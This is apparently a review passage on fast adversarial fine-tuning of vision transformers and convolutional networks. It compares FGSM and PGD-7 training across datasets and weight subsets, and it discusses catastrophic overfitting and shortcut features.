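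The datasets were Caltech, Dogs, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Flowers-102. Fine-tuning lasted 40 epochs on Caltech and Dogs and usually 20 on the others. FGSM started from the clean image, which is the version that collapses most easily in training from scratch. The table shows results for Swin-B at a perturbation limit of 8, in percent and averaged over the five datasets. Robust accuracy is accuracy against ten-step PGD, and the times are for Caltech.

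| Weights changed | PGD-7: clean / robust | FGSM: clean / robust | PGD-7, minutes | FGSM, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 77.1 / 43.9 | 78.1 / 42.9 | 810 | 231 |
| last layer | 81.6 / 37.8 | 82.5 / 36.4 | 719 | 140 |
| biases | 83.2 / 46.5 | 84.6 / 45.1 | 779 | 200 |
| adapters | 83.7 / 48.0 | 85.3 / 46.3 | 796 | 198 |

Across all four methods, FGSM lowered robust accuracy by 1.39 points and raised clean accuracy by 1.21 points compared with PGD-7. At a limit of 4, it lowered robust accuracy by only 0.39 points and raised clean accuracy by 0.35. With ViT-B at a limit of 8, it lowered robust accuracy by 1.85 points and raised clean accuracy by 1.27.

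The choice of which weights to train mattered more than the choice of attack. On Caltech, adapters trained with FGSM were more than 6 points more robust than full fine-tuning with PGD-7, and took a quarter of the time. But the best choice of weights depended on the data. With PGD-7, last-layer training did better than full fine-tuning on Dogs (34.2% against 24.5%) but worse on CIFAR-10 (35.2% against 60.1%). The dog photographs come from ImageNet, so the frozen layers had probably already learned to tell the breeds apart. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide and had to be enlarged to 224, so they look quite different from ImageNet photographs.

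### AutoAttack results

FGSM training can produce gradient masking, which a ten-step PGD test may miss. Zhao and Bagchi therefore also ran AutoAttack on 1,000 random test images from each of Dogs and Flowers. The table gives robust accuracy in percent, averaged over the four ways of fine-tuning.

| Data and limit | PGD-7 | FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs, 4 | 49.7 | 49.6 |
| Dogs, 8 | 26.4 | 25.9 |
| Flowers, 4 | 58.6 | 58.1 |
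| Flowers, 8 | 41.5 | 41.1 |

FGSM was ahead in 8 of the 16 individual comparisons, including all four with full fine-tuning. At a limit of 8, the average gap was smaller than under ten-step PGD. At a limit of 4, FGSM did worse relative to PGD-7 than it had under ten-step PGD, but by less than half a point. On Dogs at a limit of 8, switching from ten-step PGD to AutoAttack lowered average robust accuracy by 6.8 points for the PGD-trained networks and 6.1 points for the FGSM-trained ones. If FGSM had caused gradient masking, its networks should have lost more. With 1,000 images, differences of a point or so between individual networks may be due to chance.

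### Random starts, GradAlign and two-stage fine-tuning

Plain FGSM didn't collapse in these runs, so the usual remedies for catastrophic overfitting brought no benefit. On Caltech at a limit of 8, average robust accuracy was 53.7% with plain FGSM, 53.3% with a random start and 53.7% with GradAlign, which penalizes gradients that change direction. GradAlign also took 51% longer.

Zhao and Bagchi also tried FGSM in the two-stage method of Hua and colleagues, which adversarially trains the last layer and then fine-tunes the other weights. They tested every combination of attacks on Dogs. The table gives robust accuracy in percent and total time at a limit of 8.

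| Last layer | All weights | Limit 4 | Limit 8 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-7 | PGD-7 | 64.6 | 36.6 | 749 |
| PGD-7 | FGSM | 64.6 | 35.5 | 465 |
| FGSM | PGD-7 | 65.7 | 37.4 | 466 |
| FGSM | FGSM | 64.6 | 35.3 | 182 |

Using FGSM for the last layer saved 283 minutes without lowering robustness. Using it for the second stage lowered robustness by 1 to 2 points at a limit of 8.

The results are much better than those of ordinary full fine-tuning, which reached 39.3% at a limit of 4 with PGD-7. But the second stage also used a tenth of the default learning rate, so the better last layer may not explain all of the improvement. Last-layer training alone reached 69.0% at a limit of 4, more than any combination in the table, so the second stage reduced robustness on Dogs at that limit.

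### Where FGSM fine-tuning breaks down

Zhao and Bagchi gradually raised the perturbation limit on Caltech to find out when FGSM fails. Each cell gives two values for Swin-B's robust accuracy, the first after PGD-7 fine-tuning and the second after FGSM fine-tuning. The last column instead gives the lowest tested limit at which FGSM training collapsed.

| Weights changed | 8 | 12 | 16 | 24 | Collapse |
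|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 50.4 / 50.1 | 40.9 / 37.7 | 34.5 / 24.5 | 2.9 / 9.1 | 12 |
| last layer | 53.4 / 52.3 | not tested | 31.1 / 27.2 | 17.8 / 11.9 | none up to 32 |
| biases | 57.4 / 55.5 | 45.0 / 39.4 | 35.4 / 24.1 | 23.7 / 9.1 | 24 |
| adapters | 57.8 / 56.9 | 46.1 / 41.5 | 37.1 / 26.9 | 25.7 / 5.9 | 16 |

The training curves in the supplement show that FGSM's collapse under full fine-tuning already begins at a perturbation limit of 12. The main results show a serious problem only at 16, because their accuracy figures come from the epoch with the highest robust accuracy on the test images. Choosing the epoch this way works like perfect early stopping, so FGSM appears only 3.2 points behind PGD-7 at a limit of 12. Anyone who kept the final weights could end up with a much less robust network.

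Zhao and Bagchi report no collapse in any setting at limits of 4 and 8. They publish curves only for Caltech and don't report how much results vary across repeated runs. That omission matters because one-step training from scratch sometimes collapses with one random seed and not with another.

Avoiding a collapse also doesn't guarantee good robustness. At a limit of 16, BitFit remained stable with FGSM but was 11.2 points less robust than with PGD-7. Full fine-tuning with FGSM collapsed at that limit, and its best epoch was 10.0 points behind PGD-7.

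At a limit of 24, even PGD-7 failed with full fine-tuning. The network's clean and robust accuracies were both 2.94%, which suggests that it put nearly every image in the same class.

### Why fine-tuning might be more stable

Zhao and Bagchi suggest that changing fewer weights restricts how far the network's features can move, and so keeps training away from the degenerate minimum that Tramèr and colleagues described. The argument is easiest to follow for last-layer training. Let $\varphi(x)$ be the features that the frozen layers compute and $W$ the weights of the last layer. For a perturbation $\delta$, the class scores (leaving out the biases) are

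$$W\varphi(x+\delta) = W\big(\varphi(x) + J\delta + r(\delta)\big),$$

where $J$ contains the slopes of the features at $x$, and $r(\delta)$ is the part that a straight-line approximation misses. FGSM works well when $r$ is small. Training the last layer can't change $J$ or $r$, so it can't make the features more curved. It could still give more weight to features with a large $r$, but it has far less freedom than full fine-tuning.

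The approximation can worsen at larger limits even without a collapse, since $r$ usually grows with the perturbation. Zhao and Bagchi checked this by measuring the cosine between FGSM and PGD-7 perturbations on networks with FGSM-trained last layers. If both attacks moved every pixel value by the full limit, a cosine of 0.8 would mean they agreed on the direction for 90% of the values. As the limit grew, the cosine fell and FGSM reached a smaller share of PGD's loss. This explains why last-layer training with FGSM reached only 5.0% robust accuracy at a limit of 32, compared with 10.9% with PGD-7, even though it never collapsed.

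Full fine-tuning leaves every weight free to change, so restricting the weights can't explain why it was stable at a limit of 8. The robust starting weights may be the reason, but Zhao and Bagchi didn't run FGSM from naturally trained weights. The short training is another possible reason. On CIFAR-10, 20 epochs in batches of 128 are about 7,800 updates. Pan's ResNet-18 networks, trained from random weights with the same batch size, collapsed between epochs 19 and 21, about when Zhao and Bagchi's fine-tuning would have ended. Flowers has only 2,040 training images, so 20 epochs there are 320 updates.

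Pan's measurements offer some indirect support for the idea that freezing weights helps. Eight blocks of convolution weights in the later layers accounted for 58% of the squared change in weights between a checkpoint before a collapse and one after it. Training only the last layer would keep all eight blocks fixed. But Pan didn't test freezing, and also sketches how the last layer alone could cause gradient masking by making the network extremely confident without changing any of its decisions. Zhao and Bagchi's last-layer runs show no sign of this.

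### Does the result hold for convolutional networks?

The only convolutional network in Zhao and Bagchi's study is a ResNet-50 trained from random weights on Caltech at a limit of 8. Its robust accuracy was close to zero by the end of FGSM training, while PGD training remained stable. They present this as evidence that fine-tuning is more stable than training from scratch, but the comparison also changes the type of network. They chose a ResNet because transformers learn slowly from random weights. After 40 epochs of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, a transformer had reached only 26% accuracy on its training images.

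The type of network probably isn't the whole explanation, since other researchers have seen transformers collapse in one-step training from scratch. A fairer test would be to fine-tune a robustly trained ResNet-50 or ConvNeXt with each attack. Published examples are hard to find, and the larger studies of adversarial fine-tuning don't include one.

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) covers 40 sets of pre-trained weights, including natural and robust ones, for convolutional networks, transformers and hybrids. Combined with two loss functions, three ways of fine-tuning and six datasets, these give 1,440 training configurations. All of them use a ten-step attack at a limit of 4, whereas Ngnawé and colleagues used seven steps. In *An Empirical Study of the Influence of Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2024), Thorsteinsson, Henriksen and colleagues first made networks smaller by removing filters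 or storing the weights less precisely, then fine-tuned them. They set their PGD attacks to 20 steps.

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* helps with choosing which weights to change. It found that full fine-tuning for 50 epochs gave the best results overall, whereas BitFit and adapters did better on average in Zhao and Bagchi's experiments. The guide doesn't test those two methods, and only 5 of its 40 sets of starting weights are robustly trained. Natural weights usually need larger changes to become robust. When fine-tuning lasted only five epochs or changed only the last layer, robust starting weights did clearly better than natural ones. FGSM's stability in last-layer training is therefore of little use to someone with only natural weights, because the frozen features would be easy to attack.

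#### Evidence from earlier experiments

Two experiments with convolutional networks come closer to a direct test, but their results conflict. In the 2019 study by Davchev and colleagues, using FGSM at any stage left the transferred ResNet-56 with almost no robustness to PGD. Half the images in each batch were clean, which may have contributed to the failure, but the result is still a reason not to assume that FGSM is safe in fine-tuning.

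Singh and colleagues got much better results on ImageNet, where a long run of one-step training from natural weights produced a robust ConvNeXt-T. But their limit was lower than in the ResNet-56 experiment, the task stayed the same, and choosing the best checkpoint could have hidden a late collapse.

Attempts to rescue FGSM training show that it can collapse again even when it resumes from fairly robust weights. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* checks an 18-layer ResNet every 20 batches, switches to PGD when it detects a collapse, and returns to FGSM once robustness is restored. The network still collapsed again, though much less often than without the PGD repairs. In Pan's experiments, resetting a ResNet-18 to its averaged weights didn't make plain FGSM training stable either.

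These networks had already been training with FGSM, so they may have been closer to collapse than a network trained only with PGD. They were also partway through training from scratch, with a learning rate suited to that. Still, the results make it unlikely that a robust start alone can protect a convolutional network at a limit of 8, however long it trains.

#### Stability also depends on the images

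Five datasets are not enough to establish that FGSM fine-tuning is generally safe, because the images themselves can cause a collapse. Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, showed this by adding a simple pattern to every CIFAR-10 image. All images of one class received the same pattern, and each class had its own:

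$$\tilde{x} = x + \beta\, v(y),$$

where $v(y)$ is the pattern for class $y$, with values of 1 and −1, and $\beta$ is its strength. They then trained an 18-layer ResNet from scratch with FGSM. At perturbation limits of 4 and 6, training was stable on the original images but collapsed when the pattern was about as strong as the limit. With much weaker patterns, the network ignored them and trained as usual. Much stronger patterns could withstand the attack, so the network could be robust by relying on them alone.

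Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested what the network had learned by showing it images that carried another class's pattern. In one run with a pattern strength of 8 and a limit of 6, the network used both the pattern and the original image until about epoch 8, then collapsed and relied only on the pattern. A network trained with PGD continued to use both. The researchers concluded that a collapse lets the network avoid learning complicated robust features when easier ones are available.

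The same effect also appeared on other datasets, including a 100-class version of ImageNet, and with a WideResNet-28-10. Real images can contain similar shortcuts, such as a hospital's markings on its X-rays. Nobody has repeated the experiment with fine-tuning, so it is unknown whether robust starting weights would prevent the network from switching to the shortcut.
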